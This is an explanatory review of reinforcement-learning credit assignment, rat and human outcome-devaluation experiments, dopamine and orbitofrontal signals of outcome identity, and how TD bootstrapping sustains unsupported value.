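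In one test, the agent's first action determined whether the reward would depend on its last action or on a coin toss. The new method gave the last action no credit when the coin toss determined the reward. It also learned the task more reliably than the ten comparison methods when rewards were noisy, although several of them did as well or better without noise.

The credit a step earns depends on the behaviour it is compared with. Li and colleagues examined a 13-step solution to a puzzle with a key and a locked door. Nearly every step earned similar credit when the baseline was random behaviour. The steps after opening the door earned almost none when the baseline was a policy that already walked towards the goal but ignored walls.

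This method loses information about the kind of reward earlier than COCOA does, because it starts from the total return. It then trains a critic using each credit as a new reward, which reduces the detailed attribution to another set of single values.

Other recent work applies similar ideas to language models that act over many steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method called C3, which replaces one turn with a default and usually has a language model estimate how the episode would have ended. The credit therefore depends on both the default and the model. The survey also warns that knowing how an episode ended is not enough to separate luck from contribution. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) marks particular steps as relevant or not instead of spreading credit over every step, which at least gives an explicit set of steps to inspect.

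*GraphHCA* (2026) removes the need for a hindsight model. It assumes that each action has one definite result and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. Bayes' rule then reduces the hindsight ratio to the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action's credit is the logarithm of this ratio, so an action that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a credit of log 2. Two actions that both raise it from 0.2 to 0.4 get the same credit, even if they would succeed in different ways.

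## Animal tests of whether a learned value carries its outcome

Psychologists cannot inspect a rat's stored values as they could a program's, so they change what an outcome is worth and watch whether the rat's behaviour changes. In a devaluation test, an animal first learns to do something for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The animal then goes back into the apparatus, which no longer delivers food.

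The test provides no food, so an agent that stores only a single number per action cannot learn during it that pressing now leads to something worthless. It should press as often as an agent whose food is still good, although both will slow down as their presses go unrewarded. If the animals with spoiled food press less from the start, they must have stored something that links the lever to that food.

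A drop in pressing shows that the animal uses information about the outcome. The lack of a drop is harder to interpret, because the animal may know which food the lever delivers without using that knowledge, or it may still want the food.

### Lever pressing in rats

Daw and colleagues collected results from rats that made up to about ten responses a minute in the test.

| Action | Training | Effect of devaluing the food |
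|---|---|---|
| Pressing a lever | Moderate | Less pressing |
| Pressing a lever, with one action and one food | Extensive | Little change |
| Pressing a lever or pulling a chain, each for a different food | Extensive | Less of the action that earned the devalued food |
| Entering the food magazine | Extensive | Fewer entries |

In the experiment behind the magazine result, each rat worked in two chambers, with a different lever and reward in each. It earned about 500 rewards in one chamber and 50 in the other. By the end of training, the control rats pressed the familiar lever about 15 times a minute and the newer one 9 times. The experimenters then let each rat eat one of the rewards freely for an hour before the test.

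Devaluing the reward reduced pressing on the newer lever but not on the familiar one. It also reduced visits to the magazine in both chambers, so the rats kept pressing the familiar lever but went to collect the reward less often. Daw and colleagues caution that the magazine effect was statistically significant only when the analysis pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and that few other studies have measured it.

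Daw and colleagues explain the pattern with two controllers, a tree search and a cache, which each estimate an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. The controller with the more certain estimate controls the action. Early in training this is the tree search, because it makes faster use of new experience. The cache's estimates become more certain with practice, and it eventually controls lever pressing, because the lever is two steps from the food and the search is more prone to error over two steps. The magazine is one step from the food, so the tree search keeps control of magazine entries. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which also favours the tree search. Simulations reproduced the whole pattern, although they were not intended to match exact response rates.

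Extensive training doesn't seem to erase the link between lever and food. Daw and colleagues cite studies in which disabling the infralimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, made heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation again. The rats must still have had information about the outcome, even when they weren't using it to control their pressing.

Persistent pressing also does not prove that the rat has a cached value. Many psychologists describe a habit as a direct association between a stimulus and a response, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press. An actor with a well-learned policy would behave the same way, even without a critic.

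### Working for a cue

Conditioned reinforcement is a better test of stored value because the animal has to learn a new action, so an old habit cannot explain its behavior. A rat first learns that a light or sound comes before food. It then gets a lever that produces the cue but no food, and it presses the lever repeatedly.

The animal could still be pressing because the cue makes it expect food. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) calls it premature to conclude from the basic experiment that the cue has become an incentive in its own right.

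Devaluing the food before introducing the lever helps to separate the two explanations. In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) found that a rat with reason to avoid the food will still learn a new action to obtain the cue for it. Daw and colleagues take this as a sign that at least the cue's value was cached, that is, stored as a number of its own that did not depend on the food.

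Second-order conditioning adds a cue one step further from the food. The animal first learns that cue B predicts food, then that cue A predicts B, with no food in the second stage. Holland and Rescorla reported in 1975 that devaluing the food afterwards weakened rats' responses to B but not to A. This is what we would expect from a TD learner, because it learns A's value only from B's value.

In sensory preconditioning, the animal learns the two stages in the opposite order, and a TD learner should give A no value. B is worth nothing while the animal is learning that A leads to B. B gains value later, but A never appears again, so no update can pass that value back to A.

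Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested both orders. In the first experiment, 22 rats experienced cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D, 12 times each. Over the next four days, B was followed by two sucrose pellets and D by nothing. The rats then had two levers, one producing A for two seconds and the other producing C. They pressed both only a few times, with no preference for A. When the levers produced B and D instead, the same rats pressed more for B than for D.

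The rats had nevertheless learned what A led to. In a later test without levers, they spent more time at the food port during A than during C. Other researchers have found that devaluing the food normally eliminates this kind of response to a preconditioned cue, so the response depends on expecting that food.

In a second experiment, 15 rats went through the same stages in the opposite order, learning that B predicted food before learning that A predicted B. This time they worked for A about as much as for B. The two experiments differed only in whether B already had value when A was paired with it, and a bootstrapped update to A depends on that value.

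Both kinds of account have trouble explaining one part of the result. Sharpe and colleagues point out that if the rats could work out A's value from the food they expected, they should have pressed for A, and there is other evidence that values computed in this way can support conditioned reinforcement. They tentatively suggest that a cue can make an animal expect food without automatically giving it access to the food's value.

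### The salt lever

The clearest evidence against a purely scalar store comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They repeatedly slid a lever into a rat's chamber with a sound, then squirted a solution about three times saltier than seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the other side, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. Nothing the rats did to the levers changed what they got.

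The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A TD learner would have given the salt lever a negative value.

On a later day, the rats received two drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deprivation, a condition they had never been in before. The levers then appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled the salt lever almost as eagerly as the sugar lever, and engaged with it more than ten times as much as in training. This happened the first time the lever appeared after the drugs. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and a third lever that predicted nothing did not change.

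The timing rules out ordinary relearning. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) explains that in an earlier experiment of the same kind, the rats could not taste salt in their new state until after the crucial test. Storing separate values for each bodily condition would not have helped either, because the rats had never been short of salt before.

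In Pavlovian learning, a cue triggers a response whether or not the response helps the animal, as when a rat nibbles a metal lever. Most computational work had treated the values behind such responses as model-free, meaning cached and learned without a model of what leads to what. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) use the salt-lever result to challenge this assumption. They call model-free values "free-floating" because they can become detached from any specific outcome. A cached value for the salt lever would still have been negative. Dayan and Berridge conclude that at least some Pavlovian value must come from a model that preserves what the cue predicts.

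An ordinary tree search would not be enough, however, because all the rats' memories of the salt were unpleasant. A search that ended by looking up those memories would also have led them to stay away, as Dayan and Berridge acknowledge. The rat seems to need a record that this lever predicts salt, and a separate way to value salt according to its current bodily state. In the terms of Daw and colleagues' book chapter, it must keep outcomes separate from utilities. Lever pressing for food may be less flexible, since an animal sometimes has to taste a food in its new state before it changes how hard it works for it.

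A scalar store could in principle produce the same behaviour if salt deprivation turned every negative value positive. None of the three levers predicted a different unpleasant taste, which would have tested this. But Zhang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats selectively drank a bitter or sour solution that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any. Reversing every negative value would not explain why the rats chose that flavour.

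Salt appetite might also be a special case with its own inborn mechanism, but Dayan and Berridge see it as a vivid example of a wider class. In other experiments, rats developed an aversion to a food after its cue was followed by illness, even though the food was absent. This is only possible if the cue brings that particular food to mind.

### How well the habit findings replicate

The classic evidence for habits comes from rats that earned different numbers of rewards before the test. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) replots one such experiment, in which the effect of devaluation on early test trials depended on whether the rats had earned 120 or 360 rewards. Many laboratories have since found insensitivity to devaluation after long training, but the conditions that produce it are less clear-cut than the four-row table suggests.

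Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats trained for 8 days were sensitive to devaluation. The insensitivity after two days is a problem for the idea that outcomes always control behaviour at first. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), rats working for sucrose became insensitive, but rats working for pellets did not, with only five animals in each group. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with two levers showed no effect of devaluation, so having a choice of actions is not enough to keep behaviour sensitive.

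Longer training can instead make approach to a cue more sensitive to devaluation. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) studied rats that tend to approach and handle a lever that signals food. Devaluing the food reduced their contact with the lever only after extended training.

In people, the effect of long training has largely failed to replicate. The one prominent success came from Tricomi and colleagues, who had volunteers press keys for M&Ms and Fritos. After eating one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, people with one day of training pressed less for it, while those with three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, including attempts to repeat that experiment. Two later studies, one run at several sites,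 also found no difference between short and long training.

Both later studies found that most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training. The researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of those participants still wanted the snack and knew they could save it for later.

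To make the devaluation more convincing, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups sharply reduced their responses for the devalued picture, with no significant difference between them. An analysis that sorted people by how much they changed their behaviour put 71 in a sensitive group and 36 in a less sensitive one. The sensitive group included 31 of the 55 with short training and 40 of the 52 with long training, the reverse of what habit theory predicts.

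The more people disliked the devalued picture relative to the other one, the more they changed their behaviour, although the correlation was modest (0.32). Reanalysing the two snack studies gave weaker correlations in the same direction (0.20 and 0.28). This supports the suspicion that some people who appeared to act out of habit were pursuing something they still wanted, though that does not explain all the variation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had wrongly predicted that everyone would fall into a single, sensitive group.

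A different test produced the same negative result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) kept the reward's value the same but changed the task so that pressing a key made the reward less likely. In three preregistered experiments, people with three days of training reduced their pressing as much as people with less training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found no effect of repetition, and suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months to form.

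People do act out of habit when they have to respond very quickly, making well-practised responses that they would avoid with more time. A slow laboratory task lets them think about the outcome, so it is a poor test for behaviour that ignores the outcome.

The evidence that animals store a scalar value is therefore stronger for cues than for habits. A bootstrapped scalar would explain why animals work for a cue that signals a spoiled food, and why second-order responses can survive devaluation. Overtrained lever pressing is compatible with such a scalar, but also with a stimulus–response habit that involves no value. A scalar alone cannot explain lever pressing after moderate training, visits to the food port during a preconditioned cue, or the sudden attraction to the salt lever, because all three require the animal to know which outcome is coming.

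## Value errors and outcome-identity errors in dopamine and orbitofrontal cortex

Behavioural tests show that animals learn which outcome is coming, but do not show how their brains learn it. The brain's best-known teaching signal comes from midbrain dopamine neurons, which project to much of the forebrain. According to the classical theory, that signal is a TD error and contains no information about outcome identity.

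### What a scalar error predicts

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the error term in TD learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and a fully expected reward did not change their firing. These changes are phasic, meaning they are brief bursts and pauses in a steady background rate. Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in several species.

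Once a cue fully predicts a reward, animals learn little about a second cue presented alongside it, which psychologists call blocking. A TD learner does the same, because a fully predicted reward produces no error. Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking in rats by stimulating the rats' dopamine neurons with light, which is causal evidence linking dopamine to this error.

Suppose a rat expects one drop of chocolate milk, likes vanilla milk equally, and gets no further reward afterwards. If each drop is worth 1, the TD error on delivery is the value of what arrives minus 1. Two drops give an error of +1, and no drop gives −1. A drop of vanilla gives 1 − 1 = 0, so dopamine neurons should not respond to the change of flavour.

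Blocking experiments had already given reason to doubt this. Changing the sensory properties of a reward can restore learning about a blocked cue, just as changing its size can. When experimenters silenced rats' dopamine neurons at the moment the flavour changed, the rats no longer learned about the cue.

### Swapping equally liked rewards

Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the amount or the flavour of a milk reward. Each rat poked its nose into a port, where an odour indicated whether to go to the left well, the right well or either. One well gave three drops of chocolate or vanilla milk, and the other gave one drop of the other flavour. Without warning, the experimenters changed only the number of drops at each well. Later they swapped only the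 flavours. Neurons that responded to the changes in number also fired more when only the flavour changed.

The same group replicated the result with five control rats in a later study, *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They identified 80 probable dopamine neurons by the shape of their electrical signals, and 46 of these responded to reward. After a flavour swap, the 46 neurons fired more to the small reward and to the first two drops of the large one. The extra firing faded over the following trials, as it should if the rats were learning to expect the new flavour.

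A burst of this kind could show that something unexpected happened without indicating what. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) looked for that information in 30 probable dopamine neurons from seven rats, using grape and tropical punch drinks. The neurons fired more after either flavour change, but on average they did not distinguish between the two. Neurons that responded strongly to one change also tended to respond strongly to the other.

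Stalnaker and colleagues then lined up comparable trials and treated the 30 neurons as one group. They used some trials to find the typical firing pattern for each flavour change, and tested whether the patterns could identify the flavour on the remaining trials. This worked as early as 175 milliseconds after the drink arrived, but only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only in the early trials after the change. By the last ten trials of a block, accuracy had fallen to chance.

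In one block, only the middle drop of three changed flavour, so the rats tasted expected flavours before and after it. If the neurons had been responding only to taste, the method should have worked for those drops too. The pattern therefore seems to reflect a flavour the rat had not predicted. However, the neurons came from different animals and sessions, so nobody has shown that the dopamine neurons of a single rat produce a usable pattern on a single trial.

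### The same test in people

Howard and Kahnt (2018), in *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, scanned 23 hungry people who chose between two symbols to receive food odours. Each person had one sweet and one savoury odour that they rated as equally pleasant, and both odours came in a weak and a strong version. Most people preferred the strong versions. At any time, both symbols led to the same odour, one to the strong version and the other to the weak. Every 9 or 12 trials, either the odour changed for both symbols or the symbols exchanged strengths.

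Midbrain activity increased when a strong odour arrived in place of a weak one, and also when a savoury odour replaced an equally strong sweet one or vice versa. People with larger responses to better-than-expected odours tended to have larger responses to identity changes (a correlation of 0.37). The identity response was clear at its peak on each side of the midbrain but only borderline when averaged over the whole region.

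The midbrain responses to the odour swaps do not seem to reflect a preference for one odour. Someone who preferred the sweet odour would experience one swap as a gain and the opposite swap as a loss, so such preferences would make the responses to the two swaps negatively correlated across people. Howard and Kahnt found a positive correlation of 0.49. Small differences in the pleasantness ratings also failed to predict the responses.

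Stalnaker and colleagues reanalysed these scans and could tell from the pattern of midbrain activity which odour had arrived unexpectedly, with about 63 per cent accuracy against a chance level of 50. Accuracy fell to chance on the next trials, once people knew about the change. The scans measure blood flow, which reflects the activity of many kinds of cell, so this result supports the rat finding but cannot show that dopamine neurons were the source of the signal.

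A preference for one flavour is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decoding in rats. The rats showed no preference between the drinks in a separate test, and the positive correlation across neurons is also evidence against one. But the difference between the average increases for the two flavours was only just short of statistical significance, so a small preference might have contributed to the decoding. A second comparison, of firing rates after the change, showed almost no difference.

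### Errors based on inferred value

Flavour swaps test whether dopamine neurons respond to something other than value. Sensory preconditioning can help show whether the values behind their responses are always cached, because a TD learner gives the preconditioned cue, A, no value.

Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, trained 14 rats on the cue pairs A–B and C–D, then paired only B with food. In the final test, 52 probable dopamine neurons fired more to A than to C, although the rats had never received food after either. Neurons that distinguished A from C more strongly also tended to distinguish B from D more strongly (correlation of 0.63).

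Novelty cannot explain the difference, because the rats had equal experience of A and C. The error signal seems to include value that the rats inferred by linking A to B and B to food. A may instead have gained a cached value because the rats remembered it while learning about B, but Sharpe and colleagues found that rats will not work for a preconditioned cue, which makes this less likely.

The results of a newer experiment are only partly consistent with this. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. The six control rats went to the food port more during A than during C, but dopamine release was about the same for both cues. In eight other rats, the experimenters silenced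 the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex before the test. In these rats, A triggered less dopamine release than C in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and less than A did in the control rats.

Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release may differ from the neurons' firing, or that C produced an equally large response for another reason, such as resembling the other cues. It is hard to choose between these explanations with so few animals. But the effect of silencing the cortex suggests that part of the response to A depended on inference.

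### What the orbitofrontal cortex stores

The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* (Kahnt, 2022) reviews a scanning study in which symbols predicted different food odours. Activity patterns in the outer part of this cortex differed between two equally pleasant odours. Patterns in the inner part reflected how pleasant the expected odour was, regardless of which odour it was. This resembles the distinction between outcomes and utilities in Daw and colleagues' book chapter.

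Howard and Kahnt tracked the stored expectation from trial to trial by comparing the activity that each symbol evoked with typical patterns from other parts of the session. In the outer orbitofrontal cortex, the patterns matched when the expected odour was the same, even if the symbols had swapped strengths. After a change of odour, the patterns shifted towards the one for the new odour, and they shifted more in people whose midbrains had responded more strongly to the change (a correlation of 0.48).

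The orbitofrontal cortex does not seem to repeat the dopamine signal. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors* reports recordings from 831 orbitofrontal neurons in rats doing the milk task. Of these, 347 responded to reward, and their activity fitted a prediction of the reward better than an error in predicting it.

Disrupting this cortex affects some choices but not others. In one experiment that Kahnt describes, people learned which symbols predicted which food odours. The experimenters then used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in a network that includes the outer orbitofrontal cortex, and the participants ate a meal that matched one of the odours. People who had received sham stimulation stopped choosing the symbols for that odour, but those who had received real stimulation kept choosing them. In sensory preconditioning, silencing the same area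 in rats eliminates the response to A but not the response to B.

An agent with only cached values would behave the same way. The damage seems to remove the link to a specific outcome, while other parts of the brain can still supply values learned by direct experience.

### Lesions that change the error signal

If the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the expected identity, damaging it should change how dopamine neurons respond to a flavour swap. Takahashi and colleagues (2024) tested this by destroying part of the orbitofrontal cortex in nine rats and part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in nine others. They damaged only the side of the brain they recorded from. The rats still preferred the larger reward and responded faster for it, so differences in behaviour are unlikely to explain differences in the recordings.

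| Group | Extra drop | Missing drop | Change of flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Firing rises, then fades with learning | Firing falls | Firing rises, then fades with learning |
| Hippocampus damaged | No clear change | No clear change | Firing stays low |
| Orbitofrontal cortex damaged | A weaker rise | No clear fall | Firing stays high before and after |

After orbitofrontal damage, the neurons responded to familiar flavours about as strongly as the control rats' neurons did to new ones. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the rats' brains could no longer properly predict the flavour, so every delivery produced an identity error. Value errors were weaker but did not persist in this way, which suggests that another region, perhaps the striatum, can predict value without the orbitofrontal cortex.

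After hippocampal damage, the neurons did not respond to either kind of change. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus helps keep a prediction in place until the reward arrives. Without the hippocampus, an unexpected reward might quickly revise the prediction instead of conflicting with it.

The persistent identity error is an interpretation of a high, steady firing rate. Firing did not change at the swap in either lesion group, and the evidence that the groups differed comes from their overall firing levels (p = 0.03). Some other effect of orbitofrontal damage could have made the neurons respond more to milk in general. But in an earlier experiment in people, magnetic stimulation meant to disrupt the orbitofrontal cortex similarly prolonged the midbrain's response to changes in odour identity.

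### Four alternatives to a single value error

Few researchers now defend the original theory without changes. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call its original form "probably too simple". Four alternatives make different predictions about outcome identity.

**A generalised error over features.** This theory applies the TD rule to every feature an animal might predict, such as a sound, a flavour or a reward. If fⱼ(s) is 1 when feature j is present in state s and 0 otherwise, the error for that feature is

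δⱼ = fⱼ(s) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

M(s, j) is the expected discounted number of future encounters with feature j, like an entry in the successor matrix. If one of the features is the amount of reward, its column of M is the ordinary value function and its error is the classical TD error, so the dopamine response to reward is a special case of feature prediction error.

When vanilla replaces chocolate, the error is +1 for vanilla and −1 for chocolate. These sum to 0, so this version predicts a rise in average firing only if an unexpected flavour raises firing more than a missing one lowers it. Stalnaker and colleagues think this is likely, because the presence of something should produce a stronger signal than its absence. The theory also predicts that the pattern across neurons can identify the flavour.

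Suarez, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Sensory prediction errors in the human midbrain signal identity violations*, found that midbrain responses did not depend on how different the expected and received rewards seemed to the senses. If the brain predicted fine sensory detail, a larger sensory difference should produce a larger error. The finding fits better with the brain giving each outcome its own label than with it comparing outcomes in sensory detail.

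The theory does not easily explain sensory preconditioning followed by devaluation. Cue A's row in M includes B, which followed A, but not food, which the animal received only in the later stage. The theory can give A some value through B, but it has no direct way to lower that value when the food becomes unpleasant. Rats do respond less to a preconditioned cue after devaluation, so they must join the A–B and B–food links in some other way.

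The theory of **feature-specific reward errors** keeps reward as a single number and instead divides the description of the animal's situation into features. One group of dopamine neurons might calculate its error from the value attached to a visual cue, and another from the value attached to a position. Their responses would then differ as the animal moved through a complex task and become more alike when the reward arrived. This pattern appears in recordings made during navigation.

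*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine neurons projecting to one part of the striatum responded to particular visual features. The theory predicts this for neurons whose errors depend on input from a visually responsive area, but the responses could also have come directly from another visual region, the superior colliculus.

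In its simplest form, this theory predicts no response when one reward replaces another of equal worth. To predict a response, it would need to treat flavours as features with their own values. The extra detail in the errors identifies the part of the situation that predicted a reward, which could help learning, but it does not identify the reward.

Millidge and colleagues' Reward Bases model gives food and water separate values and errors. If food arrives instead of expected water, the food error is positive and the water error is negative, even if the animal wants both equally. Some dopamine neurons should therefore respond more to food errors and others to water errors.

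Millidge and colleagues tested this with old recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures predicting different amounts of juice or banana. If all the neurons encoded the same value, those that fired most for the largest juice reward should also have fired most for the largest banana reward, but the correlation between the two responses was close to zero. One neuron fired below its background rate after the picture for a large piece of banana, although this was the monkey's second favourite reward.

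All 19 neurons fired more for rewards the monkey valued more, but in 7 of them the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. When Millidge and colleagues shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times, they never found as many as 7 such neurons. Most neurons seemed to mix errors about both rewards, but in a simulation the model could still learn the correct value of each reward from such mixtures. They acknowledge that one monkey and 19 neurons provide only a preliminary test.

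The same model explains a swap between chocolate and vanilla milk less easily. Both are sweet drinks that meet much the same needs, so a critic with one value for food and one for fluid would produce no error. It would need a separate value for each flavour to produce one.

Dopamine might signal only salience, meaning that an event is important or unexpected, and so make the rest of the brain learn faster. Any swap of one reward for another would then produce a burst, whether or not the reward's value had changed. Kahnt points out that such a signal should be the same when A replaces B as when B replaces A. The decoding results in rats and people suggest that the two signals differ, although they don't rule out a salience response alongside a more specific one.

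### Neutral cues as a test

Because flavour swaps involve rewards, they cannot easily distinguish a generalised error from an elaborate set of reward values. Costa and colleagues used the first stage of sensory preconditioning, which involves no reward. Their rats heard cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D. Dopamine release was similar for all four cues at first. With repetition it fell for all of them, but more for B and D, which the rats could predict.

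In five other rats, the experimenters reversed the order after training, so that B and D came first. The dopamine response to B and D returned immediately. In six more rats, they exchanged the second cues, so that A led to D and C led to B. B and D were familiar and still came second, so only the pairing had changed. Dopamine release rose again, although more slowly than in the other experiments.

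| Theory | Response to the exchange of neutral cues |
|---|---|
| One scalar value error | None |
| Generalised error over features | Yes, because the wrong cue arrived |
| Feature-specific reward errors | None, unless the cues have value |
| Separate value for each kind of reward | None, unless the cues have value |
| Salience | Yes, if it depends on specific expectations |

The exchange is the strongest recent evidence against theories that use only reward. A defender of those theories could argue that new sounds have some value of their own because they might provide useful information. Costa and colleagues reply that responses to A and C shrank during training, whereas value of this kind should have made them grow, as responses to a food cue do.

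Salience is harder to exclude. A salience signal could explain the exchange only if the brain stored an identity prediction somewhere, namely that A leads to B in particular. But the signal itself could be a single number for the size of the surprise. Costa and colleagues measured total dopamine release, so they could not tell whether the response to an unexpected B differed from the response to an unexpected D.

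Researchers still disagree about whether to extend the reward-error theory or replace it. In their 2026 review, Dudhabhate and Costa expect the TD theory to be either substantially improved or abandoned.

### Whether the signal or its targets identify the outcome

A dopamine signal that responds to identity errors need not encode the outcome's identity. The orbitofrontal cortex already receives information about what the animal smells and tastes, so a dopamine burst could trigger learning there while the sensory input could determine what is learned. Howard and Kahnt found that midbrain responses correlated with changes in orbitofrontal patterns. This fits such a mechanism as well as a more detailed dopamine signal, because the correlation concerns only the size of the midbrain response.

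Artificial stimulation provides better evidence that the targets supply at least some of the content. In one experiment, researchers activated dopamine neurons when rats received an expected reward, and the rats learned about a cue despite conditions that would normally block that learning. The rats responded less to the cue after the reward was devalued, so they had learned which reward it predicted. The stimulation did not reproduce the natural firing pattern for that reward. Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the rat's sensory input might still have shaped the firing during stimulation, but they could not test this with their data.

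The wiring also makes a detailed signal difficult to use, because each dopamine neuron's output spreads widely. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* describes a simulation in which such broad connections could still carry a usable set of separate errors to the striatum, so the arrangement is possible in principle. Showing that the brain learns from the pattern of dopamine firing would require an experiment that changed the pattern while keeping the total the same.

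A signal can also encode something other than value without helping to preserve provenance. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that dopamine at the back of the mouse striatum reflects errors in predicting the animal's own actions. This signal reinforces repeated pairings of a sound and an action, whatever their value. It could therefore help build stimulus–response habits that do not depend on the outcome.

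The evidence for stored outcome identity is strongest in the orbitofrontal cortex, where imaging, recordings and disruption experiments all support it. The evidence that dopamine neurons respond to identity errors is also good, but the claim that their firing specifies the outcome rests mainly on data from 30 neurons and one set of brain scans. The brain may use both a dopamine signal that specifies the outcome and sensory information at the dopamine neurons' targets, but only the second is well enough established to explain how animals learn outcome identity.

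These experiments show that a brain can store which events follow which, and use those links to work out a value when needed. They did not test whether it stores how much of a cue's value comes from each outcome, such as food or water, as a full record of provenance would require. When experimenters silence the orbitofrontal cortex, a rat loses its response to the preconditioned cue but keeps its response to the cue that was paired with food. The simplest explanation is that the brain stores outcome identity separately from its cached values.

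## How bootstrapping keeps up value that no reward supports

A TD update raises a state's value whenever the next state's stored value is high enough, whether or not a reward supports that stored value. In the three-room corridor, an arbitrary starting value of 0.5 at B gave A some value before the agent had received any reward. The reward at the exit eventually corrects the values of all three rooms, but in some other environments such errors disappear much more slowly, or never. Unsupported value, also called phantom value, is estimated value that no reachable reward justifies. Bootstrapping can preserve it for a long time, and under some conditions makes it grow.

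### A loop with no reward

Suppose state X always leads to state Y, Y always leads back to X, and neither step gives a reward. The correct values are both 0, but the critic has stored 10 for each. The numbers might be left over from a reward that has since disappeared, or a programmer might have chosen them as starting values.

With a learning rate of 1, the new values of X and Y are both 0 + γ × 10. Each sweep through the two states multiplies both values by γ.

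| γ | TD error on the first sweep | Sweeps until both values are below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 459 |
| 1 | 0 | Never |

When γ is 1, the update target for X is Y's value of 10, and the update target for Y is X's value of 10. The TD error is exactly 0, so the agent can go round the loop forever without learning anything. The same would happen with any other number, as long as both states had it.

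A lower learning rate makes the decline even slower. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, each sweep removes a thousandth of the value, and the two values take 4,603 sweeps to fall below 0.1. TD learning removes differences between neighbouring values much faster than it lowers a level they share. If X starts at 15 and Y at 5, then after 20 sweeps X is about 9.86 and Y about 9.74. They nearly agree, but both are still almost 10 too high.

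Programmers sometimes put unsupported value into a critic on purpose. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describe a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the car gets over the top, so starting values of 0 are too high everywhere. Only the places the car visits lose value, which drives it somewhere new until it finds the way out, without random exploration. This works because each step brings a real penalty, and the empty loop has no such penalty.

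### Small errors that add up

The loop is a special case of a general result. Let ρ (rho) be the expected TD error at each state for a given set of values V, which Sutton and Barto call the Bellman error:

ρ = r + γPV − V

Moving ρ to the other side gives V = (r − ρ) + γPV. This is the Bellman equation for a world with the same transitions but with rewards of r − ρ, so the critic's values are exactly correct for that world, even if they are wrong for the actual one. In the loop with γ = 0.9, ρ is −1, so r − ρ is 1, and a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

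The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it is not evidence that the agent is pursuing the implied reward, r − ρ. The implied reward is more useful as a check on a trained critic.

The true values satisfy the same equation with no error term. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the critic's total error:

V − V_true = −(I − γP)⁻¹ ρ

The inverse matrix is again the successor matrix M, so the value error at a state is minus the sum of the expected TD errors at the states that may follow, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to that state. In a task that never ends, each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, TD errors of the same sign can therefore add up to a value error a hundred times their individual size.

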